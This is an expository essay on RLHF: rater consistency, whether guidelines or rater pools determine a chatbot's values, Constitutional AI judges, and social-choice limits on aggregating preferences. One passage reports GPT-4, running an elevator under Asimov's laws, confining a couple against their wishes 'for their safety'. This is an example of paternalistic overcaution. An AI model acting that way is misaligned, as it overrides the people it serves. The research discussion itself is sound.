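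Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency was related to traits such as race, gender, age, education, income and politics among 97 of the raters. None of these traits had more than a small effect. The largest estimated difference, between women and other raters, was 0.04 on a ratio that averaged a little under 1, and it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore probably not exclude any of these groups on a large scale. But it would exclude many people who are relatively permissive about harm, so a developer that did this would make its chatbot stricter while believing that it had only improved its data.

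### When one answer is clearly better

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons have a clearly better answer, and that raters probably have stable preferences about those. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this. Participants compared two answers to their own past questions, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

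Clearer preferences were more stable, consistent with the reply, but people still failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences. In some of these cases, they may have switched to rating the answers about the same, which also counted as a change. The percentages are rough because the study included only ten people.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found another sign that raters' choices can be shallow. Fifty people chose between pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They did not object in 91% of these cases. One person had rejected an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. When the page presented it as their choice, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

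Some participants may have noticed the switch and not bothered to object, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. Those who forgot a choice did not necessarily make it at random, and they might choose the same answer again. The experiment gives more reason to doubt raters' explanations than their choices.

Close comparisons can still have a large effect on a reward model. Wu reversed the labels on 30% of the training pairs and measured how often a small reward model then changed its choice on new pairs. The model changed its choice 40% of the time when the reversed pairs were the closest ones and 23% of the time when they were the clearest. The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that undecided raters do, because they would get only some of the close pairs wrong.

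### Weak preferences

Another reply is that a choice can vary and still be informative. Someone who would choose A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula can represent as a reward gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable.

One objection is that the formula does not distinguish between the reasons a person's choices vary. The person may weigh real considerations differently on different days, or may choose A whenever it appears first. In the second case, the model would learn an effect of the rating page's layout instead of a preference. Collecting more ratings on the same page would not help, because the same bias would affect them all.

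Developers can also influence choices through the question they ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes in a driving game with fixed points for each outcome. Training people to judge routes in a particular way changed which routes they preferred, and in some settings so did changing only the question. Comparing chatbot answers is a different task, but if raters often form their preferences while rating, the developer's wording could influence those preferences, which favours the guidelines claim.

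### What an agreement rate of 73% can mean

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Very different groups of raters could produce this figure. If each rater independently has an 84% chance of choosing A, two raters agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Two randomly chosen raters also agree with this probability if 84% of raters always choose A and 16% always choose B.

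| Imagined raters | Two raters agree | A rater repeats an earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| All have the same weak preference and follow it 84% of the time | 73% | 73% |
| All agree on the 46% of comparisons with an obvious answer and guess on the rest | 73% | 73% |
| All make fixed choices, but 16% have different values | 73% | 100% |
| All make fixed choices, but 16% understand "helpful" differently | 73% | 100% |

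Real raters are surely a mixture of these cases, which call for different remedies. More raters per comparison would help with error and weak preferences, and clearer guidelines would help with differing criteria. Neither would settle a disagreement about values, where someone has to decide whose view counts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement between raters is not error. In two datasets where several people had compared the same answers, they found substantial disagreement on 39% and 24% of the pairs. They then read samples of the disputed pairs to identify likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, unclear requests to about a fifth, and errors in the answers to only 14% and 24%.

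If Zhang, Wang and colleagues are right, much of the disagreement reflects real preferences, though often about style rather than morals or politics. That fits the evidence that raters influence a chatbot's manner more than its opinions. However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and did not ask the raters to judge the pairs again. A rater with no opinion might also pick the longer answer just to have a basis for choosing.

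Ouyang and colleagues did not report how often InstructGPT's raters made the same choice when shown the same comparison twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 27% disagreement between raters was instability. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost of a rating project. Repeating items would help separate the first two rows of the table from the last two. Telling differing values from differing criteria would also require asking raters what they thought "helpful" meant.

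## Whether the guidelines or the raters decide

The guidelines claim, that a model's values come from the developer's instructions whoever the raters are, needs four premises:

1. The developer writes the guidelines on what makes an answer better.
2. It hires people who can apply them and drops people who can't.
3. It corrects the mistakes that remain by answering questions, checking ratings and revising unclear instructions.
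4. Guidelines that raters apply correctly show which answer is better in nearly every comparison.

If all four are true, another pool would produce much the same ratings and therefore much the same model.

OpenAI's early projects fit the premises about writing guidelines, hiring raters and correcting their work. Anthropic's 2022 assistant fits them badly, because its raters mostly used their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that Anthropic banned only a few raters, for very poor data. It calls these raters' role "evidence", because they informed the developer instead of extending its judgment. The claim that the guidelines decide therefore doesn't hold for every developer.

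Even OpenAI's guidelines probably left more than a few comparisons open. A company can write guidelines, hire carefully and correct mistakes, and still leave half the comparisons open. If written guidelines had been enough, OpenAI would have needed only careful readers, but it chose contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers. A second pool chosen the same way might give similar ratings, even on comparisons the guidelines left open, because its members also thought like the researchers.

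### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive rating, in which people apply a rule the developer wrote, from descriptive rating, in which they give their own view.

When two prescriptive raters disagree, one has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, so the developer should correct the label or rewrite the rule. Disagreement between descriptive raters may be what the researcher wants to record, and correcting it would destroy information. A social media company training a filter to enforce its content policy therefore needs prescriptive ratings, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

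Röttger and colleagues warn against data that neither records a range of opinions nor applies one rule consistently. The guidelines OpenAI published for evaluating InstructGPT partly mix these two approaches. OpenAI ranked the criteria, which is prescriptive, but told raters to choose the answer they would rather receive in borderline cases, which is close to asking for an opinion.

To test how much written rules matter, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another group received detailed guidelines and decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group with only a short definition.

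| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Like Krippendorff's α, Fleiss' κ corrects for chance agreement. The detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. Raters given the short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as those giving personal views, which suggests that they were using their own opinions too. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) likewise found that specific written criteria made raters of toxic language more consistent.

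This is good evidence for the guidelines claim when the guidelines are detailed, and against it when they are only a few words long. An instruction to prefer the more "harmless" answer is more like the short definition. The task was also easier to write rules for than chatbot comparisons, because it involved one subject, one kind of text and a yes-or-no answer, while a chatbot's raters have to judge poems, medical advice and arguments about abortion.

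Even long guidelines have gaps. Facebook's moderators had about 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues note that extensive legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation. They also cite earlier work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it. They therefore recommend hiring a varied group of raters even when the raters only have to apply a rule.

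### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Mental health is a harder test because raters have to weigh one risk against another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers on eight aspects of safety and quality. The psychiatrists had similar training, the same instructions and a calibrated rubric. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, generated the answers in response to invented messages from users with symptoms of varying severity.

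The researchers measured the psychiatrists' agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. On one of the eight aspects, another measure of agreement was negative, meaning the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict.

The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). If the guidelines decided the ratings, the reverse would be more likely, since the safety rules are clearer for suicide than for ADHD. In interviews, one psychiatrist described putting safety first, another described trying to keep the person engaged, and the third described paying particular attention to culture. Someone who puts safety first may want a chatbot to send a suicidal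 user to emergency services at once, while someone who values engagement may worry that the user will then stop talking.

Some of the psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Some of this disagreement would matter less in RLHF, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same answer from a pair. Three people are also too few to show how psychiatrists in general would differ. The study does show that a shared rubric and similar training are not enough to produce similar ratings. A rubric can list what to score without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

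### What workers copy from instructions

Instructions can also influence workers in unintended ways. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language models, most of which consist of questions that paid workers wrote. The instructions usually included a few sample questions. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's sample questions shared one pattern of words, and 60.5% of the questions workers wrote had the same pattern.

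One dataset tests whether models understand how long events last. All three of its sample questions about duration began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions workers wrote. That might be the natural way to ask, so the researchers had graduate students write questions from the instructions with and without the samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with the samples and 38% of those written without them. In a second task, the share of questions using a pattern that asks for somebody's name was 32% with the samples and 8% without them. Only ten students took part, but the differences are large.

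The habit also affected models. When Parmar and colleagues trained a small model only on questions that followed the pattern, it scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on new questions of that kind and 42.2 on others. The gap was much smaller for a larger model.

These workers wrote text rather than rating it, so they were more like the contractors who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning. But guidelines for raters contain examples too. If a developer illustrates "helpful" with three long answers full of bullet points, raters may learn to reward bullet points. The chatbot's style would then come from the person who wrote the guidelines, consistent with the guidelines claim, but that person would not have chosen it deliberately.

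### How often principles leave the choice open

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many comparisons a set of written principles can settle. They call the rest "discretion", a term from legal theory for a judge's freedom to decide when the law does not determine the outcome.

For each principle, they ask which of two answers follows it better. The principle gets a value of 1 if the first answer does, −1 if the second does, and 0 if there is no clear difference. Every pair of answers then belongs to one of three classes:

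- Consensus: at least one principle has a value other than 0, and all such values have the same sign.
- Conflict: at least one principle has a value of 1 and at least one has a value of −1.
- Indifference: every principle has a value of 0.

One pair from Anthropic's 2022 data concerns a user with no work experience who wants to invent some to get a job as a lawyer. The user has just agreed that their résumé is bad. One answer is to ask whether it is bad because the user hasn't done the things listed on it, and the other is to offer help fixing it. The question better fits the principles of avoiding professional advice and putting the common good first, while the offer better fits those of being helpful and being non-threatening. The values are therefore 1 for each of the first two principles, −1 for each of the second two and 0 for the remaining 17. The pair counts as a conflict, and the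 rater chose the question.

The classification depends heavily on which principles are on the list. If the list had contained only the principles about being helpful and non-threatening, there would have been a consensus for the offer, and the same choice would have gone against that consensus.

Buyl and colleagues applied this method to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from a group called PKU-Alignment.

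| | Anthropic | PKU |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus among principles | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict between principles | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Human choices against a consensus, as a share of consensus cases | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The principles therefore left about half of Anthropic's pairs and 61% of PKU's to the rater. In most of these, no principle favoured either answer. Of all pairs, raters followed a consensus in only about 36% in Anthropic's data and 33% in PKU's. If these figures were typical of real guidelines, the claim that guidelines settle nearly every comparison would be false.

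However, Buyl and colleagues took the 21 principles from a later Anthropic project that asked the public to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's raters had never seen them, so the 28.9% does not measure disobedience. Some of the principles also contradict each other. One puts the common good above individual rights and preferences, while another puts individual liberty above collective welfare. A developer would probably remove such contradictions or state which principle comes first.

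Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, lists other places where someone can settle what the principles leave open, such as the instructions to raters, the rules for breaking ties and the method of combining ratings. PKU's raters, for example, had to rank an answer with no risk in any of 19 harm categories as safer than one that was unsafe in at least one. This rule could settle a pair when none of the 21 borrowed principles favored either answer. Razeghi still concludes that the raters "hold the real decision-making power", but this does not follow if the developer writes the tie-breaking rules.

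PKU's more specific guidelines may help explain why its raters went against a consensus half as often as Anthropic's. But the two datasets contain different answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What the 28.9% contains

A rater who flipped a coin would go against a consensus 50% of the time, so Anthropic's raters followed the principles more often than chance. Buyl and colleagues call the cases where raters went against the consensus "arbitrary", but several things could have caused them.

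GPT-4o judged which answer followed each principle better, and its reading was not the only reasonable one. When the researchers asked other models which answer was better overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's consensus in 9.3% of Anthropic's cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. GPT-4o itself did so in only 0.65%, as expected, since the consensus came from its own judgments. A human rater who disagreed with GPT-4o about what counts as cruel would appear to be acting arbitrarily.

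Careless mistakes by raters are another possible cause, but they probably don't explain everything. A reward model should learn little from random mistakes because they follow no pattern. Yet the two reward models that the researchers trained on Anthropic's comparisons still went against the consensus 21.8% and 22.9% of the time. The models may have learned something from the raters that the 21 principles did not cover, such as a dislike of evasive answers. The models also made their own mistakes, since they predicted only about 75% of raters' choices.

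The cases where principles conflicted show more directly how raters used their discretion. For each pair of conflicting principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the raters' choices agreed with each one, then converted the counts into a ranking, much as chess ratings summarize wins and losses. Anthropic's raters didn't side with any principle every time, but they gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom.

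These apparent values may owe more to the task than to the raters. Anthropic collected this part of its data to make the model less harmful, so raters had good reason to rank helpfulness low. PKU's data includes separate labels for which answer was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking from the safety labels differed from the one for raters' general preferences on 32.1% of pairs of principles, and the ranking from the helpfulness labels differed on 25.6%. The values that ratings seem to express can therefore change with the question the developer chooses to ask.

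The reward models also picked up the raters' priorities. The rankings from the two models trained on Anthropic's data differed from the raters' ranking on 14.3% and 20.5% of pairs of principles, where unrelated rankings would differ on about 50%. The researchers then used these reward models to train chatbots, with much weaker results. A Llama chatbot's ranking differed from the raters' on 69.0% of pairs before this training and 71.2% after it. But the researchers measured this ranking by asking the chatbot to judge other models' answers, whereas RLHF trains a chatbot to write answers, so its writing may have changed more than its judgments did.

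### Whether another pool would choose differently

Even when raters have a lot of discretion, the choice of pool matters only if different people would use that discretion differently.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared two kinds of raters on MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. Jha limited the main analysis to the 2,885 pairs on which both raters in each group agreed, to avoid breaking ties. The crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. In another 14.4%, one group called the answers equal and the other picked a winner.

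These figures may exaggerate the effect of changing the pool. Suppose every rater, expert or not, had the same 82% chance of preferring answer A. Leaving ties aside, when the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the crowdworkers would still contradict the experts about 9% of the time. With only two raters of each kind per pair of answers, the data cannot show how often two pairs of crowdworkers would contradict each other.

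Changing the rater pool had little effect on averages. Both pools ranked the six models that wrote the answers in the same order, and a model's win rate typically differed by about 2 percentage points between pools. Jha estimates that with ten models, there would have been an 86% chance of the pools ranking them differently, because the models' scores would have been closer together.

Jha suspects that reward models are more sensitive than such rankings because they learn from individual labels. This is plausible only for differences that follow a pattern. A reward model can learn, for example, that experts consistently mark down a certain kind of medical error that crowdworkers miss. Random contradictions will mostly cancel out in training, as they did in the rankings.

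### When a model applies the principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, seems at first to settle the dispute because it replaced human raters with a list of written principles for judging harmlessness, although people still compared answers for helpfulness.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the method in two phases. The first starts with a model trained to be helpful even when a request is harmful. The model answers harmful requests, a copy of it criticizes each answer using one principle drawn at random from the list, and the original model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, each with a new principle, the developer fine-tunes a new model on the rewritten answers.

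In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn principle. These choices replace raters' comparisons in reinforcement learning.

The judge now has to interpret the principles. Under one of Anthropic's principles, the judge picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. People disagree about what such a person would say to a user who wants help writing a cruel joke. He and colleagues note that a model applying the rule "minimize harm" might count only physical harm in one case and also count reputational harm in the next. The method does not check whether the randomly drawn principle is relevant to the request.

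Drawing principles at random also leaves conflicts between them unresolved. If two principles favour opposite answers and are drawn equally often, the judge will choose each answer about half the time, and the reward model will learn to score them almost equally. Because the developer has not decided which principle matters more, the chatbot's behaviour will depend on how the judge applies other principles or on the starting model's tendencies.

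He and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. After the researchers told it that time had passed, it let the couple out because holding them longer might do more harm than good. Both decisions applied the same rule, which doesn't specify when confinement becomes a harm.

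AI judges can also be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to any principle. Jha had three open models judge pairs of answers from MultiPref, and their choices reversed on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. When one model used a different output format, its verdicts matched its earlier ones only 47% of the time. Larger commercial models may do better, but writing down principles isn't enough to ensure that judges apply them consistently.

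Better drafting can help. Using 5,000 scenarios based on real conversations with chatbots, He and colleagues tested two remedies from law. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, as a government agency might when turning a vague statute into regulations. The other was to tell the models which method of interpretation to use. Both made a panel of models more consistent in judging whether an answer complied with a rule, but the models could still all agree on a reading that the rule's author never intended.

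*Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests supplementing the principles with a collection of decisions by people from varied cultural backgrounds on particular cases, to show what the principles mean. This would make the principles more definite but would also bring back human raters and the question of whom to choose.

Constitutional AI is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot's values must come from a pool of raters. It is weaker evidence that they come from the written principles, because earlier training had already shaped how the judge model applied terms such as "harm" and "ethical". A different judge model given the same principles might produce a different chatbot.

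### What guidelines can settle

Guidelines can settle a comparison when their author foresaw the kind of case and the rule clearly favours one answer. If the guidelines put truth first, an answer with a false statement about a drug loses to an accurate one, whoever the rater is. The developer also controls the main priorities by choosing what to ask raters for. When OpenAI stopped putting helpfulness first and told InstructGPT's evaluators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, it did not need new evaluators with different values.

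Raters have more influence when a rule depends on degree, such as whether one answer is "much" more helpful and only "slightly" more harmful. They also make the choice when two rules conflict and the developer has not ranked them, as in the résumé case, or when the answers differ in a way the guidelines don't cover, which may often be tone or length. In Buyl and colleagues' figures, this last situation seems more common than open conflict, at least for the principles they tested.

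A developer can also influence raters' choices without writing another rule, through whom it hires and how it discusses hard cases with them. Raters who go beyond the written guidelines therefore may not be following their own values.

Better records would help separate these influences. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually record only a label, not the guideline behind it, and proposes that they record both. If raters could also mark "no guideline applies", a developer could count how many comparisons its guidelines settle.

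### The missing experiment

The most direct test would combine several rater pools with several sets of guidelines and train a model on each combination. Every pool would compare the same pairs of answers, and every model would start from the same base model.

Suppose researchers used two pools, A and B, with either a short definition of harm or detailed rules, and then measured how many sensitive requests each chatbot refused. These invented figures show three possible results:

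| Who decides | Pool A, short definition | Pool B, short definition | Pool A, detailed rules | Pool B, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raters | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| The guidelines | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The raters, but only when guidelines are short | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Based on the hate speech experiment, the last row is the best guess for subjects on which a developer can write clear rules. The study of psychiatrists suggests that even detailed rules might not make the pools agree on subjects such as suicide.

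The researchers would need at least two pools of each kind, because any two groups of people will differ a little by chance. They would also need to repeat each training run, include answers that differ in the values they express as well as ordinary ones, and report the results separately for each topic. An average over all requests could hide a large effect on answers about abortion among thousands of ratings of recipes and code.

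As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied both the raters and the guidelines and then trained models on the resulting ratings. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different groups but gave everyone the same definitions. Röttger and colleagues changed the guidelines but didn't train a model on the results. Jha compared two rater pools without changing the guidelines or training any models.

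Large developers may already have some of the necessary data. OpenAI revised its guidelines during the InstructGPT project, and some of its contractors probably worked under more than one version. A company with such records could train one model on these contractors' ratings from before a revision and another on their ratings from after it. If the prompts and answers were similar, any difference between the models beyond the usual variation between training runs would come mostly from the guidelines.

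## Whether any rater pool could represent humanity

Raters decide many of the comparisons that guidelines leave open, so some critics of small pools want raters who represent everyone. Better recruiting would help a developer get a fair sample of people, but the developer would still have to decide who counts as "everyone" and how to combine their conflicting judgments in one model.

### What random selection can do

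Suppose a developer picked 40 adults at random from the whole world and asked them about a question that divides humanity evenly. In about 95% of such samples, the share on either side would be within about 15 percentage points of 50%. With 1,000 people, it would be within about 3 points. For a share p and a sample of n people, this margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard formula for a random sample's margin of error does not include the size of the population, so 1,000 randomly chosen people can measure the opinion of the world about as well as that of one large city.

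Representing small groups requires much larger samples. A random sample of 40 people has a 67% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of humanity. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten members of that group, and the margin of error for those ten alone would be about 31 points.

These margins don't apply to a pool that a developer hired, because the formula assumes that everyone had the same chance of selection. Someone who had never heard of Upwork had almost no chance of joining InstructGPT's pool, and someone who often disagreed with OpenAI's researchers had little chance. Ratings from users have a similar flaw. In *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt point out that ChatGPT's users are probably younger and better educated than the public.

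Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest choosing raters the way organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members, by lot while balancing traits such as age and region. People could also elect raters or delegate their say to someone they trust. A few public trials have tested parts of this, but González Barman and colleagues think a panel that truly represents the world's population is hardly possible.

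### How one score turns a majority into near-unanimity

Even in a perfectly representative sample, raters would disagree, and RLHF would exaggerate the size of the majority. If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the answers' rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With a drift penalty (β) of 0.1 and a starting model that gave both answers equally often, the optimal chatbot gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

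Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this in one formula. The chatbot's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(starting model's probability) × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. They report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to the 100th or the 10th power.

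| Raters who prefer A | Chatbot gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically always |

A β of 1 would preserve the raters' proportions here, but only because the starting model was neutral. It would also leave the chatbot close to the starting model on everything else, so developers don't use it.

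The starting model can also override the majority. If it gave B 99% of the time, the trained model would give A only about 37% of the time with the same 60–40 split and a β of 0.1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the bias would remain even if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer practically disappears, "preference collapse".

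Real models show signs of this. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) measured the distance between models' and Americans' answers to international poll questions, with 0 meaning identical distributions. Tuning increased the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for a Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for the GPT-3 models. The tuned models had usually also had supervised fine-tuning, so preference training may not have caused the whole change.

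The usual penalty keeps the chatbot's language close to the starting model's and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues weight these two effects separately, which lets a developer restore the raters' proportions without tying the model so closely to its starting point. Xiao and colleagues also change the penalty, and in tests their version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in one small model and 41% in another.

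Proportional answers are a good idea only when the disagreement among raters is worth preserving. If four raters in ten misread a drug dose, a chatbot that answered proportionally would give the wrong dose 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues got their best results from a setting between the usual one and full proportionality, and they suspect that errors in the ratings are one reason. To know which disagreements to preserve, a developer has to be able to tell errors from differences in values.

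### Three raters and no winner

With three or more answers, a majority may not exist at all. Suppose a user asks whether to lend a brother money. Answer A says yes, B says no, and C sets out both sides. Three raters rank them as follows:

- Rater 1: A, B, C
- Rater 2: B, C, A
- Rater 3: C, A, B

Suppose three raters compare answers A, B and C. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so every answer loses to another by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three the same score. Training on these scores would leave the chatbot answering as the starting model did, although none of the raters was indifferent.

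The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that this trouble is general. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Whether RLHF meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted preferences | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Yes, training can produce scores from any mix of choices |
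| Consistency | If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C | Yes, because scores are numbers |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B | Yes in the simplest case, but it can fail |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two | No |
| No dictator | No single person's ranking always becomes the group's | Yes, if several people's ratings count |

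Two of the entries need qualifying. OpenAI had a single rater judge most comparisons, so one person came close to being a dictator for a given prompt, though the reward model also learned from other people's choices on similar prompts. Unanimity can fail when the reward model is too simple. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, and finds that the Bradley–Terry method and broad generalizations of it fail basic conditions of this kind. A large reward model learns its own features, so it may do better.

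In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can align an AI system democratically, even with representative raters. This is true but weaker than it sounds, because the theorem leaves many rules available to anyone willing to give up one of its conditions. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that a group must relax the independence condition to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. RLHF already relaxes it, though nobody seems to have chosen RLHF for this reason.

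Mishra also uses Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the right of at least two people to decide their own private matters. In Sen's example, a prudish man would like nobody to read a racy novel, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the lewd man reads the novel, though both would have preferred that the prude read it.

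Mishra infers that RLHF cannot respect every user's private preferences. But the conflict in the example arises because each man cares about what the other reads. A developer could ignore such preferences and let users settle private matters in their own conversations. This would sometimes override a unanimous wish, which seems a minor drawback when the wish is about someone else's reading.

### The voting rule hidden in the reward model

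Conitzer and colleagues show how much the choice of rule for combining rankings can matter with an example of 23 people ranking three options, which could be chatbot answers.

| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Another method, ranked pairs, drops the narrowest of the three majorities (A over B, 12 to 11) because they form a cycle, so B wins. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.

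In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In the example, the reward model would score C highest, although raters prefer B to C by 13 to 10. B would have scored highest if the raters had never been shown A, the answer that came last. With a β of 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the chatbot would give C about 62% of the time, B 35% and A 3%, even though A was the first choice of eight raters.

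Near-copies of an answer can also change the winner under this rule. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add B2, a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below it. A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins because of an added answer that nobody prefers to B. Chatbots often produce several similar answers to a prompt, so this could happen in practice. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work showing that weighting the comparisons differently can protect against it.

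### Strong preferences and weak ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the problem to "hidden context", anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include who the rater is, their mood, and whether the developer asked for the more helpful or the safer answer.

In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If including the information makes answers one point less useful for four students in five and 20 points more useful for the fifth, it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points. Yet four comparisons in five favor omitting it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

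The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average would. This hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of fanatics. If preferences vary in the same way for every answer, the Borda count and the average produce the same ranking. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot always reveal which answer is best on average, however many people take part.

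Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They assume that each person gets a satisfaction between 0 and 1 from each answer, and that people with stronger preferences choose more consistently:

P(a person picks A over B) = σ(s × (satisfaction from A − satisfaction from B))

The number s measures how decisive people are. When s is 5, someone who gets a satisfaction of 1 from A and 0 from B picks A 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means people might get, on average, only half the satisfaction they could have had.

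With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 when s is 5. To see why, imagine that 11% of people get 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 89% get nothing from A and 0.05 from each of the others. In every pairing, the two answers win about equally often, because a few people who nearly always choose A balance many people who lean slightly the other way. The average satisfaction from A is about 0.11, against 0.04 for the others, but the comparisons contain no sign of this.

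| Method | Worst-case distortion | When s is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | D | 2.5 |
| Nash learning | D | 2.5 |
| RLHF, free to move away from the starting model | At most D² | At most 6.4 |
| RLHF, kept close to the starting model | Can grow exponentially with s | No guarantee from these results |

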